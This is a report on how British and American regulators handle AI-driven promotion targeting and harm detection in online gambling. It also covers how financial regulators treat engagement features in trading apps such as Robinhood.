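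Some vendors sell tools for both protection and promotion. Marionneau and colleagues describe a platform called Bet Buddy, which uses a single algorithm to group customers for protective messages, personalization, promotions and customer retention. Another vendor, Xuvi, lets its clients customize what counts as problematic behavior on their own sites. Combining the two functions is largely efficient, since both need accurate data on how people gamble. But a company can also use a warning sign, such as unusually heavy play, to decide who gets better offers, as Sky Betting's marketing team did.

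One advantage of running both models in the same company is that a high risk score can immediately block a promotion, however profitable the promotion-response model predicts it will be. This requires no new data, only a rule that the risk score takes priority.

Marionneau and colleagues would prefer an independent authority to run one detection system for all operators. Such a system could identify customers who lose a moderate amount on each of five apps but a great deal in total. Heirene and colleagues found that the number of betting accounts a customer has, by itself, added almost nothing to account data, but a central system would also have data on the actual bets on each app, which should be more informative. However, the authority would hold a detailed record of everyone's gambling, which many customers would not want.

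If companies keep running their own models, Marionneau and colleagues want regulators at least to define what the models measure and which thresholds they use. Independent research is limited because companies control the data. Of the 31 academic studies in the review, five had declared direct funding from the industry and another 12 had reported ties to it.

A regulator could start by asking how many promotions the company sent to customers its own model had already flagged, because that question doesn't require agreement on how to define harm.

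## Gambling regulators: British rules and American limits on AI targeting

When a British betting company finds strong signs that a customer is being harmed, it must stop sending that customer marketing and new bonuses. The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies in Great Britain, imposes this duty through a code that online operators must follow to keep their licenses. Each American state writes its own rules, and most have few on who may receive a promotion. Several regulators and lawmakers are now trying to restrict the use of AI to choose promotions.

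### Acting on signs of harm in Great Britain

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule requires operators to match their response to the risk. They must take milder action when the signs of harm are weak, escalate if that doesn't work, and take strong action immediately when needed. They may have to stop marketing to the customer or close the account. Once a customer shows strong indicators of harm, operators must stop marketing and offering new bonuses to them, and must use automated processes to act in time.

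Customers can contest automated decisions. The code also tells operators to review each case manually, but the law firm Harris Hagan reads the Commission's explanation as requiring a review only if the customer objects. On that reading, an operator can pause bonuses for thousands of flagged customers at little cost.

The main weakness is that each operator defines "strong indicators" for itself. Some respondents to a consultation wanted the Gambling Commission to specify the action for every indicator, but it chose to set minimum standards. Others feared that fixed categories would stop companies from adapting to their own customers, according to the Commission's *Consultation response*. Flexibility is useful to a company with a good model, but also to one that would rather not flag its best customers.

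As a partial check on this, the code requires operators to compare the number of customers they contact about possible harm with published rates of problem gambling for the product. If the rate were 5%, a company with 100,000 customers should be contacting at least 5,000. But a company could reach that number by sending emails, and the Behavioural Insights Team's trials found no sign that emails reduced deposits or losses. The comparison also doesn't show whether the company contacted the right people.

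In one enforcement case, the Commission found that an operator's only automatic controls were financial backstops, which act when spending reaches a set amount. The operator had been slow to identify customers whose behavior showed strong signs of harm, and wasn't evaluating whether its interactions with customers worked. Sky Betting's financial triggers similarly missed its customer RTM because he was too poor to reach them. His claim covers a period before the current rule, which requires operators to look at behavior as well as spending.

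The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), in effect since October 31 of that year, repeats the ban on bonuses for customers who show strong indicators of harm. The best evidence that such a ban would help is still the Australian opt-out trial, though its participants were volunteers rather than people a company had flagged.

### Marketing, money checks and stakes

Other British rules apply whether or not a company has flagged the customer.

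| Subject | What online operators must do | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing consent | Let customers opt in separately for each type of gambling and each channel, such as email or text | May 2025 |
| Bonus terms | Require no more than 10 times the bonus in bets before withdrawal, and not tie one offer to several types of gambling | January 2026 |
| VIP customers | Check affordability, signs of harm and source of funds first, and make a senior executive responsible | October 2020 |
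| Financial vulnerability | Check public records, such as bankruptcies and court debts, when net deposits pass £150 in 30 days | February 2025 |
| Online slots | Cap stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for customers aged 18 to 24 | April and May 2025 |
| Self-exclusion | Block anyone registered with Gamstop, the national online scheme | March 2020 |

The marketing rule makes it harder to move customers from one product to another. An operator can still predict which bingo players would try side games, as Sky Betting did, but it can't email casino offers to a bingo player who agreed only to bingo marketing. But once a customer opts in to casino emails, the company can use a promotion-response model to choose how many to send and what to offer.

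Enforcement matters because one mistake can reach many people at once. In 2022 the Commission fined Sky Betting £1.17 million for emailing a free-spins offer to more than 41,000 people who had excluded themselves and about 249,000 who had opted out of marketing. The company had recorded these customers' choices but failed to apply them.

The cap on bonus terms makes a bonus a better deal for the customer. Suppose a casino gives a customer £10 but requires £500 of bets before the customer can withdraw it. If the casino keeps 5% of stakes on average, those bets cost the customer £25, more than the bonus. Under the cap, the casino can require at most £100 of bets, which cost the customer £5 on average. The customer then has less reason to keep playing, though a company can still send the offer to whoever is most likely to deposit more.

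British VIP rules require operators to check whether a customer can afford to lose the money. FanDuel's published account of its own process doesn't seem to include this check. British operators had already cut their VIP numbers sharply under an industry code before the Commission's rule took effect, so the rule doesn't explain all of the decline.

The financial vulnerability check would probably have applied to RTM, whose reported losses averaged about £375 a month. But it finds only people whose money troubles appear in court records or another public register. Someone who is gambling with rent money and borrowing from relatives will usually pass. The Commission has also piloted more detailed assessments based on credit data, which would catch more of these customers but raise stronger privacy objections.

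A limit on slot stakes doesn't require the company to detect anything. Each spin of a British online slot must take at least 2.5 seconds, so a customer can make up to 1,440 spins an hour. At that pace and a 5% hold, the average loss is £360 an hour at £5 a spin and £144 at £2. Those are still large sums, but no personalized offer can raise the average hourly loss on a single game above them.

The effects of these rules are hard to measure because the Commission applied each one to the whole country. But the slots limit changes at age 25, so researchers could compare customers just under that age with those just over it, who are otherwise much alike. With account data from several operators, they could see whether the lower limit reduces losses or only leads people to play longer.

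### What American states usually require

A typical American state sets a minimum age of 21 for sports betting and requires sportsbooks to offer self-exclusion and limits that customers set for themselves. The Massachusetts rules listed in Justia's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* are fairly representative, with separate parts on minors, temporary bans, limits (which the state calls "play management") and advertising. Self-exclusion generally applies only within the state, so someone who self-excludes in one state may still be able to bet in a neighboring one. In Great Britain, the self-exclusion scheme Gamstop covers every licensed online operator.

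States enforce clear prohibitions more readily than broad duties. Massachusetts bans credit-card deposits, and in July 2025 it fined DraftKings $450,000 for accepting 242 of them from 218 customers, as InGame reported. That was the state's largest fine for a gambling violation. In March 2026 the state fined five sportsbooks a total of $80,500, and four of the eight fines involved bets on college players, according to Dorson's *Massachusetts Regulator Issues Eight Fines Totaling More Than $80,000* (2026). An inspector can count credit-card deposits, but needs data and an agreed measure of harm to find out whether a model sends too many offers to people with gambling problems.

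New Jersey has gone further than most states in specifying the warning signs. Tupikova's *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory* (2026) reports that the state softened its draft, then in October 2026 wrote 10 triggers into regulation, along with three phases of intervention and account closures. Operators had already been running such a system under the regulator's guidance. Focus Gaming News' *New Jersey proposes mandatory responsible gaming rules* lists most of the triggers as proposed, including betting more than $1 million in 90 days, canceling three withdrawals in 10 days, and finishing two sessions in a week with less than a dollar left.

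New York's regulator has proposed a very similar list. Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets* describes 11 triggers, including deposits of more than $10,000 in a day or $100,000 in three months. A customer who meets one of them first gets information about protective tools. At the second stage, the customer must watch a video. At the third, the sportsbook suspends the account until the customer has spoken to its head of responsible gambling.

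The VIP lawsuits show how much the choice of trigger matters. Kavita Fischer allegedly deposited more than $208,000 with DraftKings in three months, twice the New York threshold. RTM's losses would not have come close to that threshold, but the trigger for finishing with an empty account might have caught someone like him, who was betting all the money he could get. Other triggers will flag many people whose gambling is not a problem. One applies when time in the app rises by half, so a fan who usually spends an hour a week there could trip it by spending 90 minutes when the football season starts.

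Sending a message to a customer flagged by mistake does little harm, but messages have also had little benefit in trials. The evidence is better for the conversation at the third stage, since phone calls to heavy losers in Norway reduced their gambling for a year. New York would therefore reserve its most promising measure for customers who have already been through two weaker ones. Legal Sports Report's description doesn't mention any requirement that sportsbooks stop bonuses when a customer meets a trigger, which British operators must do.

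Pearson reported that DraftKings says it already follows New Jersey's thresholds. If so, New York's version would mainly let the regulator punish lapses, such as when DraftKings' existing system let a reporter who was visibly chasing losses become a VIP. A leading advocate told ProPublica that the New York proposals were "nothing more" than "the appearance of reform". Brian O'Dwyer, who chairs the state's gaming commission, presented them as a chance for the industry to act before the commission imposes rules the industry likes less.

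### The Massachusetts rule on addictive algorithms

In August 2023, three years before the Times reported on DraftKings' model, Massachusetts adopted the most detailed American limits on how a sportsbook may use customer data. DraftKings and FanDuel opposed the regulation, but the commissioners dismissed most of their concerns, according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Approves Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulation* (2023). The regulation took effect on September 1, according to Hunton's *Massachusetts Sports Wagering and Data Privacy Regulations Take Effect*.

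The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Sports Wagering Data Privacy* regulation (205 CMR 257) lets sportsbooks use personal data to run and advertise their business. Other uses require separate consent, which customers can't give by closing a window, so Sky Betting's "accept and close" banner would not have qualified. But a sportsbook doesn't need this consent to profile customers for its own promotions, because advertising is a permitted use.

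The regulation controls those promotions with a list. A sportsbook may not use customers' data to promote particular bets or offers based on:

- a period when the customer did not use the app;
- bets made by the customer's friends or other contacts;
- the customer's actual or predicted income, debt, health or occupation;
- the customer's use of limits, cooling-off periods or other protective tools;
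- an algorithm, machine learning or similar system that the sportsbook or its vendor knows or reasonably expects will "make the gaming platform more addictive".

Several of these match practices that critics have alleged elsewhere. The ban on using dormancy would cover a bonus sent because a customer had gone a few days without betting, as the plaintiff in *Vest* describes, though the rule doesn't apply to that case because the plaintiff lives in West Virginia. A host in Massachusetts also could not base an offer on a customer's recent cool-off.

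The list is less clear about models that combine many inputs. DraftKings' score reportedly included an estimate of how likely each customer was to stop gambling. Such an estimate usually depends heavily on how long ago the customer last bet. The regulation covers information "derived from" customer data, so the commission could argue that an offer driven by this score is partly based on dormancy. A sportsbook could reply that it based the offer on predicted response, and that dormancy was one input among dozens. The same dispute could arise over income, because a model that never predicts income can still learn that people who make large deposits respond well to large bonuses.

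The clause on addiction is broader but harder to apply. The regulation doesn't define "addictive". A promotion-response model is meant to make some customers gamble more, but more gambling is not always addiction. To show a violation, the commission might need evidence that the offers increased chasing losses or made it harder for people to stop, and that the company expected this.

The words "reasonably expected" matter because, without them, a sportsbook could protect itself by never checking, and "should have known" matters for the same reason in the RTM case. According to Vixio's *Massachusetts Signs Off On Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulations*, the commission kept "reasonably expected" when it revised the clause and specified that it refers to the expectations of the sportsbook or its vendor. A warning like the one former employees say they gave DraftKings would be good evidence of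 what the company could expect, if it concerned a sports-betting model in Massachusetts. However, the model that Jayden Butts tested was for the online casino, and 205 CMR 257 covers sports betting.

The regulation also requires sportsbooks to analyze customer data to help people with gambling problems, and to report to the commission at least every six months. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and an explanation of how the company uses it. RTM began his case in Britain with a similar request. In November 2025 the commission scheduled a closed session on the technology operators use for the required analysis, citing the need to protect trade secrets, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Materials* (2025). Secrecy may make companies more open with the regulator, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the analysis identifies people with gambling problems.

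### The Massachusetts review

Five days after the Times article, the commission opened a review. Its chair, Jordan Maynard, told the executive director, Dean Serpa, to ask DraftKings for details and to examine how every sportsbook in the state uses AI, according to the Taiwanese news report *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估* (方, 2026). Commissioner Paul Brodeur found the article disturbing. He also noted that Massachusetts is one of the few states, perhaps the only one, whose gambling rules mention AI, and that shops use similar technology on their customers all the time.

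The commission had already set up a working group and, in November 2025, had asked the International Gaming Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, to study AI in gambling, including marketing and tools for safer play.

The commission could ask companies for each promotion model's inputs, the quantity it maximizes, and the share of offers that went to customers whom the company's own risk system had flagged. This could reveal more than asking whether companies use AI, since nearly all of them do. The commission already has the power to collect reports on risk analysis, and it obtained comparable account-level data for its study of stake limits.

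Maine, by contrast, has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos doesn't add one, according to Tupikova's *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (2026). A regulator without such a rule can still ask operators how they use AI, but it would have to rely on general rules about advertising or fairness to act against a practice it objected to.

### What the SAFE Bet Act would ban

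The most sweeping American proposal is a federal bill sponsored by two Democrats, Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Bet Act* (2025) would make sports betting illegal except in states whose programs the Attorney General had approved. To win approval, a state would have to bar sportsbooks from using AI to track an individual's bets, create an offer aimed at a specific person, or create a gambling product "such as a microbet".

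Other parts of the bill would probably change the apps more. Sportsbooks could not take bets after a game starts, which would end live betting and most microbets, whether people or AI designed them. They could not offer VIP programmes, or bonuses that encourage customers to deposit when their balance is running out. The bill would also set up a national self-exclusion list.

A less noticed clause would require a sportsbook to tell the customer, before taking a bet, the actual odds of winning as the company calculates them. For a same-game parlay, the customer might see a 35% chance of winning next to a payout of 2.43 times the stake, and could work out that the bet returns an average of 85 cents on the dollar.

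The affordability rules appear to have a drafting gap. A sportsbook could accept no more than five deposits a day from a customer, and it would have to run a check before taking more than $1,000 in bets in a day or $10,000 in 30 days. The check can consist of verifying that "the proposed deposit" is no more than 30% of the customer's monthly income. Read literally, this tests each deposit alone. Fischer's 446 deposits averaged about $470, and a deposit of that size would pass for anyone earning more than about $1,600 a month. Fischer also averaged slightly under five deposits a day. Comparing the month's total deposits with income would fix the problem.

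Tonko and Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in March 2025. They have since pushed for it again, and Blumenthal described "a perfect storm of addiction", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Lawmakers push for federal sports betting safeguards*. PolicyRisk's *SAFE Bet Act* page lists the Senate version as introduced, the earliest stage. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

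State bills have copied its language on AI. InGame reports that an Illinois bill is almost identical. Oklahoma's bill stalled in 2025, according to the legislation tracker *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A New York bill to stop sportsbooks from using AI to track betting habits and personalize advertisements was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

New York's gaming commission may act before the legislature does. In October 2026, it formally proposed a rule that would bar AI-tailored offers and suggested bets by all gambling licensees, including casinos and racetracks, according to Tupikova's *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (2026).

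### Would a ban on AI stop risk detection too?

As written, the SAFE Bet Act's ban on using AI to track an individual's bets would outlaw most risk-detection models, because they work by tracking individuals' bets and the clause has no exception for safety. The sponsors probably didn't intend this. The *SAFE Bet fact sheet* (2025) from Rep. Paul Tonko's office describes a ban on using AI to track habits "and offer individualized promotions", and Courthouse News also reported it as a ban on tracking people in order to send them offers. But the bill itself lists tracking and promotion as separate offenses.

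New York's proposed rule would ban operators from using AI for promotions and suggested bets but would still let them use it to look for gambling problems. Massachusetts requires operators to analyze data for that purpose.

Brad Allen, an analyst at the consultancy Eilers & Krejcik Gaming, complained more broadly to InGame that lawmakers are making AI "some kind of boogeyman" when it is just another tool for improving products and marketing. His complaint has some merit. The SAFE Bet Act doesn't define artificial intelligence, and a sportsbook can do a great deal of harm without AI. A simple rule that sends a bonus to everyone who lost $1,000 last week would target heavy losers more directly than an uplift model.

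Banning only AI could leave some gamblers worse off, because a company without an uplift model might go back to rewarding the customers who lose the most. The SAFE Bet Act avoids this by also banning VIP rewards, but a state law that copied only its AI clause would not prevent it.

Companies could also dispute what counts as an individual offer. If a sportsbook sorts a million customers into 5,000 groups and gives each group its own bonus, each offer goes to about 200 people, and the company could argue that none of them is individual. To cover these offers, a regulator would have to define personalization by whether an offer is based on a customer's betting data, regardless of the software or group size.

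The British rule mostly avoids these disputes because it restricts who may receive a bonus. Companies can't give one to a flagged customer, whether they choose recipients with a neural network, a spreadsheet or a host's judgment. But the rule protects only customers whom the company flags, while a ban on personalized offers protects everyone, including people whose problems no model has found. A state could adopt both. Of the two, the British rule would be easier to enforce and would interfere less with ordinary customers, provided the regulator set the threshold for flagging customers.

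### Intrusive checks

Many bettors dislike the idea of showing a bookmaker their payslips, and some will refuse. Their objection is reasonable because a gambling company that holds income data could use it in its marketing. Massachusetts addresses that risk by banning promotions based on actual or predicted income, so a sportsbook there may not use income data from a check to choose offers.

How many people a check inconveniences depends on what triggers it. The SAFE Bet Act uses the amount staked, which is a poor guide to losses. A customer who stakes $10,000 in a month, much of it the same money bet repeatedly, loses $450 on average at a 4.5% hold, but $1,920 if it all goes on parlays at New Jersey's 2025 hold. The British check uses net deposits, which track losses much better. It also starts with public records, so the customer doesn't have to send anything.

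It seems sensible to use a light check at a lower threshold and a thorough check at a higher one. Leaving most customers alone means the light check will miss some people, as it might have missed RTM.

### Driving customers to unlicensed sites

Gambling companies warn that strict rules push customers toward unlicensed sites, which offer none of the protections. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related point when welcoming the state's proposals: "Only legal, regulated gaming have such safeguards in place."

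The people the rules are meant to protect are the most likely to leave the regulated market. Someone who has self-excluded, or whose bonuses have stopped, has more reason to look for another operator than someone who bets $10 on Sundays. In the small Australian study of young adults, almost half of the participants had used sign-up offers that Australia prohibits, probably through offshore companies.

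A rule can still reduce total harm if some people leave licensed apps for unlicensed sites, depending on how many leave and how much worse off they are. Suppose a rule reduces harm by 30% among people with gambling problems who stay with licensed apps, while those who leave suffer twice as much harm as before. The rule reduces total harm as long as fewer than about 23% of them leave. If unlicensed sites are no more harmful than the licensed apps were, the rule reduces total harm unless everyone leaves.

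Nobody has good figures on how much gambling moves to unlicensed sites, because those sites don't report to regulators. Licensed operators' data can't supply them, since a customer who quits looks the same as one who moves offshore. Bank and card records for the same households before and after a rule change would be more informative, though they would miss cash and some cryptocurrency payments.

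The risk of pushing customers offshore also differs from rule to rule. A ban on live betting removes something many customers want and can find offshore. Stopping unsolicited offers to flagged customers should drive fewer people away, because those customers may not have been looking for the offers. Regulators worried about displacement therefore have a good reason to start with limits on such offers.

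American customers can also move from sportsbooks to event-contract apps, a legal alternative that operates under federal rules. In *How the Federal Rules for Prediction Markets Fall Short*, Lipton (2026) argues that these rules protect customers less than state gambling laws do. If a state restricts its sportsbooks, some customers may therefore move to an app that the state doesn't license.

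## Trading apps: how financial regulators handled designs that encourage trading

Trading apps let people buy and sell shares and riskier products on their phones, and many use the same kinds of notifications and rewards as betting apps. Financial regulators oversee these apps, and the regulators' record is a good guide to the protection customers can expect when the law treats a wager as a financial product.

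Trading differs from betting because shares have tended to rise over long periods, while a sportsbook's customers lose on average however they bet. The US S&P 500 returned about 187% in the ten years to January 2025 and Britain's FTSE 100 about 21%, according to *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025). Financial regulators therefore generally want people to invest, but worry that apps will push them to trade too often, which adds costs, or to take risks they don't understand.

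About 1.6 million British adults use a trading app, and almost half of them are aged 18 to 34, according to The Paypers' *FCA publishes findings from its trading apps review*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, asked several companies to demonstrate their apps. The FCA concluded in *Gaming trading* that the companies had used "an extensive behavioural design toolbox" and that many of the features were a cause for concern.

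### An experiment on an imitation trading app

*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment, run for the FCA, that tested whether such features change behavior. It involved 9,140 people in Britain, about half of whom used trading apps. Each participant received 50 pence of real money to divide among six companies' shares and three funds on an imitation app. Prices then moved randomly for five minutes, rising by an average of 4% a minute. Participants could keep trading, for a fee of 2% of each trade's value, or switch to a typing task that paid a penny per correct entry. Because the price movements were random, the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and then type.

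One group used the plain app, and each of the other four saw one added feature.

| Feature | What participants saw | Number of trades (plain app: 13.6) | Share of trades in the riskiest investments (plain app: 36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | A pop-up about price moves every 15 seconds | +1.5 (11%) | +3.5 points |
| Points and prize draw | A 70% chance of points for each purchase, with more points improving the odds of winning £10 | +1.6 (12%) | +2 points |
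| Leaderboard | A ranking of traders by their returns | No clear change | No clear change |
| Flashing prices | Red and green flickers as prices moved | No clear change | No clear change |

The prize draw was worth a tenth of a penny to the average participant, but it increased trading by 12%. The notifications shifted trades toward risky investments, possibly because they covered only medium- and high-risk shares. Neither feature made people's final portfolios riskier, so participants were probably buying and selling risky shares more often.

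No feature clearly lowered trading returns, but the experiment could hardly have detected such an effect. Each additional trade reduced returns by about 0.1 percentage points, so 1.5 more trades would reduce them by about 0.15 points. Random price moves made individual returns vary so much that, with about 1,800 people in each group, the margin of error was nearly two points either way.

The features cost people money more clearly by distracting them. All four drew people away from the typing task, which cut their earnings from it by 8% to 25%, or roughly one to four pence, far more than the fees on one or two additional trades.

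Flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with low financial literacy, and notifications and the prize draw increased it more among women. Among people aged 18 to 34, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. These results are less certain than the main ones because the study included many subgroup comparisons, and some differences could be due to chance.

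The researchers also gave participants an adapted version of the PGSI. They found no sign that the features made final portfolios riskier for people with gambling-like behavior than for others. Everyone in a group saw the same feature, so the experiment did not involve personalization. But if people react as differently as these results suggest, a promotion-response model could learn whom to notify.

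### Real accounts

*Playing the market* examined the real accounts of 176,159 investors over seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. The researchers grouped apps by whether they had none or one, two to four, or at least five engagement features. The median user of an app with at least five made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with none or one. Users of apps with at least five were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to have realized losses of more than 2% of their income, after adjustment for age, gender and length of membership.

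Most of that gap disappeared when Gathergood and colleagues accounted for who traded cryptoassets and contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on the price of an asset that the customer doesn't own, leaving a difference of 0.8 points. Only the apps with the most features offered these products, so the researchers could not tell whether the features did little harm themselves or did harm by steering people into the products.

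The FCA had asked the firms for any tests of how their features affected customers. As of the end of 2022, none had run any. By 2023, DraftKings, by contrast, was testing how customers responded to its promotion model, though it measured revenue rather than harm.

### Massachusetts and Robinhood

Robinhood, a commission-free American trading app, earns much of its money from firms that pay to receive its customers' orders, so it benefits when customers trade more. In 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator accused it of treating trading like a game to lure young, inexperienced people into risky trades, according to Insurance Journal's *Robinhood Settles Massachusetts Regulators’ Trading Case for $7.5 Million* (2024).

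The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), which settled the case, describes the features. Digital confetti fell after a customer's first trade. New customers received a free share by "scratching off" an imitation lottery ticket. People waiting for a debit card could move up the list by tapping a picture of it up to 1,000 times a day. Some customers who had just deposited money received a notification that choosing stocks is hard, with a link to the stocks whose prices were changing the most.

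About half of Robinhood's customers were investing for the first time. More than 200 Massachusetts customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and 25 of them together made 125,790 trades. These are extreme cases among nearly 487,000 accounts in the state, and the order does not establish that the app's features caused the frequent trading.

There is better evidence that notifications increase trading than that confetti does. Gathergood and colleagues cite a French experiment in which confetti and encouraging messages did not affect risk-taking, and another in which celebratory messages and badges raised trading by 5.2%. They also cite Moss (2022), which found that Robinhood customers traded 25% more right after a notification about a price move of 5% or more.

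Under the settlement, Robinhood permanently gave up several features for Massachusetts customers, including confetti, imitation games of chance and general notifications promoting lists of popular stocks. It had already dropped many of them. The settlement doesn't ban notifications about price changes in shares a customer owns, although these are more personal and closer to the kind that Moss studied.

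Robinhood paid a fine of $7.5 million, which also covered a separate data breach, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations about the app. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, the company later pointed out that the order contains no finding that the app's features broke the rules. This is a fair reading, at least of the order's account of the facts. The order faults Robinhood for failing to supervise its features properly, and finds that it violated broad duties to supervise staff and observe high ethical standards. Other companies therefore can't learn from the order how many notifications are too many.

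### The SEC's proposal on predictive models

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, tried to write a general rule on designs that encourage trading. Its existing rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, requires them to act in customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, so it doesn't cover an app that encourages trading without making a recommendation.

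The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have filled this gap. It covered any technology that predicts, guides or optimizes for investment behavior when a firm interacts with customers. Firms would have had to take three steps:

1. Evaluate and test the technology to find any conflict of interest.
2. Determine whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's.
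3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

Suppose an app can send a customer one of two notifications. One promotes options trading, which 4% of recipients take up, earning the firm $10 per customer who does. The other promotes a diversified fund, which 6% take up, earning it $1 per customer who does. A model that ranks by expected revenue sends the first, because it earns an average of 40 cents per recipient, compared with 6 cents for the second. The firm could rank by the expected number of trades instead of revenue, but that might still favor the firm. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to check the effect on customers, for example by testing different versions of the model against each other.

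The SEC gave other examples that resemble practices in betting, such as identifying customers who are likely to stop using the service. It argued that disclosure would not be enough, because a firm would have to explain a complex model that keeps learning, and the explanation would be long, technical and soon out of date. The FCA's experiment supports this doubt. People whose app had engagement features spent more time on it but did not consult the key information about risk more often, and flashing prices made people consult it 10% less often.

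Firms had opposed new rules before the SEC proposed this one. When the SEC asked for comments on engagement features in 2021, Robinhood argued that conflicts of interest are not new and that investors can deal with them if firms disclose them properly. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, also generally opposed new rules.

The proposal arguably covered too much. It would have applied even to a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to suggest a mix of investments. Firms that couldn't explain how a complex model produced its results might have had to modify it or stop using it with customers. That would be reasonable for a model designed to make people trade more, but burdensome for software that drafts routine advertisements. The SEC could have limited the rule to models that increase trading or the firm's revenue.

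The SEC's commissioners voted three to two to release the proposal for public comment, according to JD Supra. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, and said any future action would require a new proposal. The SEC gave no reasons in its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

A rule like this would restrict a sportsbook much more than a broker. Customers can make money from investments, so a broker can often change its model to benefit both itself and them. When a casino's model ranks customers by how much more they will lose, the model's purpose is to help the casino profit from those losses, and the casino could eliminate the conflict only by ranking customers some other way.

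### Bans and limits on risky products

European and British regulators have applied stricter rules to two products. One is the binary option. Like an event contract, it pays a fixed sum if, for example, the FTSE 100 is above a certain level at 3 p.m., and nothing if it isn't. In 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) temporarily banned the sale of binary options to retail customers in the EU. The FCA made the ban permanent in Britain in 2019.

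Customers usually trade contracts for difference (CFDs) with leverage. At 20:1, a customer who puts up £100 gains or loses as much as if they had invested £2,000, so a 5% price move in the wrong direction loses the whole £100. ESMA cited studies by national regulators in which 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money. It restricted CFDs rather than banning them, and Britain adopted similar rules.

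| Rule for CFD providers | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage caps | In Britain, no more than 30:1 on major currencies and 5:1 on individual shares | A customer can still trade as often as they like |
| Bonus ban | No cash, credit or gifts to encourage retail customers to trade | Notifications and other prompts can continue |
| Loss protection | Close positions when too little of the customer's money remains, and never let the account fall below zero | The customer can deposit again |
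| Loss warning | Publish the percentage of the provider's own retail accounts that lose money | A customer can ignore it |

The bonus ban limits personalization the most, because a CFD provider that can't offer bonuses has no use for a model that chooses who gets them. It also protects customers whose problems nobody has noticed, unlike the British gambling rule that stops bonuses only for customers with strong signs of harm.

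A sportsbook could easily publish a loss warning too, since it knows how every account has performed. The warning would correct the common belief among bettors that they roughly break even, but it might do little for someone who knows they are losing and is betting to win the money back.

CFDs are still risky under these rules. *Playing the market* covers a period after the rules took effect. In that study, 21% of people whose app offered CFDs had traded them, and customers opened two-fifths of their CFD positions with leverage of 20:1. Of the CFD users who had closed positions, only 36% made a gain. These figures don't show that the rules failed, because customers might have lost more without them, and markets were falling for part of the period.

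### The Consumer Duty

Most trading apps also sell ordinary shares, which nobody proposes to ban. In Britain, the FCA deals with these apps mainly through the Consumer Duty, which took effect on July 31, 2023 for products on sale. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA expects them to avoid "designing features which exploit the behavioural biases of consumers" and to test whether their products suit their intended customers.

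The Duty applies to results, so a company can't satisfy it just by getting customers to tick a box. A trading app would still have to consider whether its notifications were foreseeably harming customers, even if every customer had validly agreed to receive them under the Court of Appeal's test in the Sky Betting case.

Firms must also monitor whether some groups of customers, including vulnerable customers, get worse outcomes than others. The FCA defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Its guidance groups the causes into poor health, difficult life events, low financial resilience and limited capability, and lists addiction under health. A firm should therefore take a customer's addiction into account if it knows about it, but the Duty has no list of signs of compulsive trading and no rule on when a firm must stop sending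 prompts.

This flexibility allows the FCA to act against a harmful feature that didn't exist when it wrote the rules. It also leaves firms a lot of room to decide that their own features are acceptable. In a 2025 review, the FCA found that all the trading-app firms it examined knew they needed to use notifications responsibly. That is a weak standard, and the review also found that some firms weren't properly checking whether customers understood high-risk investments.

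### When trading becomes compulsive

Risk disclosures may not help a customer who makes 60 trades a day, often at night, while falling behind on debts, because this customer probably knows the risks well. A ban on binary options would not help either if the customer trades only shares.

Tests of a customer's knowledge and experience may make it easier for heavy traders to buy complex products, because trading gives them experience. When a British customer buys a complex product without advice, the firm must check that they have enough knowledge and experience to understand it. Before September 2020, Robinhood customers could meet one of its conditions for options trading by completing more than four trades. A firm that gives personal advice must also check that an investment suits the customer's goals and ability to bear losses, but trading apps mostly let customers choose for themselves.

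Rules on conflicts of interest would help more, because they could stop the app from using the customer's habits to prompt more trades. They wouldn't require the app to intervene if the customer kept trading unprompted.

British gambling rules are better suited than financial rules to a customer at risk of harm, because they require operators to look for signs of harm and respond to them. Gamstop, the self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, does not cover trading apps.

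FCA research suggests that firms could look for similar signs. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood and colleagues worked with a gambling researcher to build an index of eight warning signs, including day trading, night trading, frequent deposits and investing while at least 90 days behind on a debt. Only 0.35% of investors showed five or more signs, and another 3.0% showed three or four. About a quarter of people who traded CFDs showed at least three. Investors with more signs tended to have worse returns and were more likely to suffer large losses, even after the researchers accounted for CFDs and cryptoassets.

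The index is experimental, and it partly reflects how the products work. People usually hold CFDs for a short time, so many CFD traders will count as day traders whether or not they have a problem. An earlier FCA survey that used an adapted PGSI found gambling-like problems in 3.75% of trading-app users, more than the 0.35% whose accounts showed the most warning signs. As with betting, account records and questionnaires identify different people, and a firm would need to decide how many missed cases and false alarms to accept.

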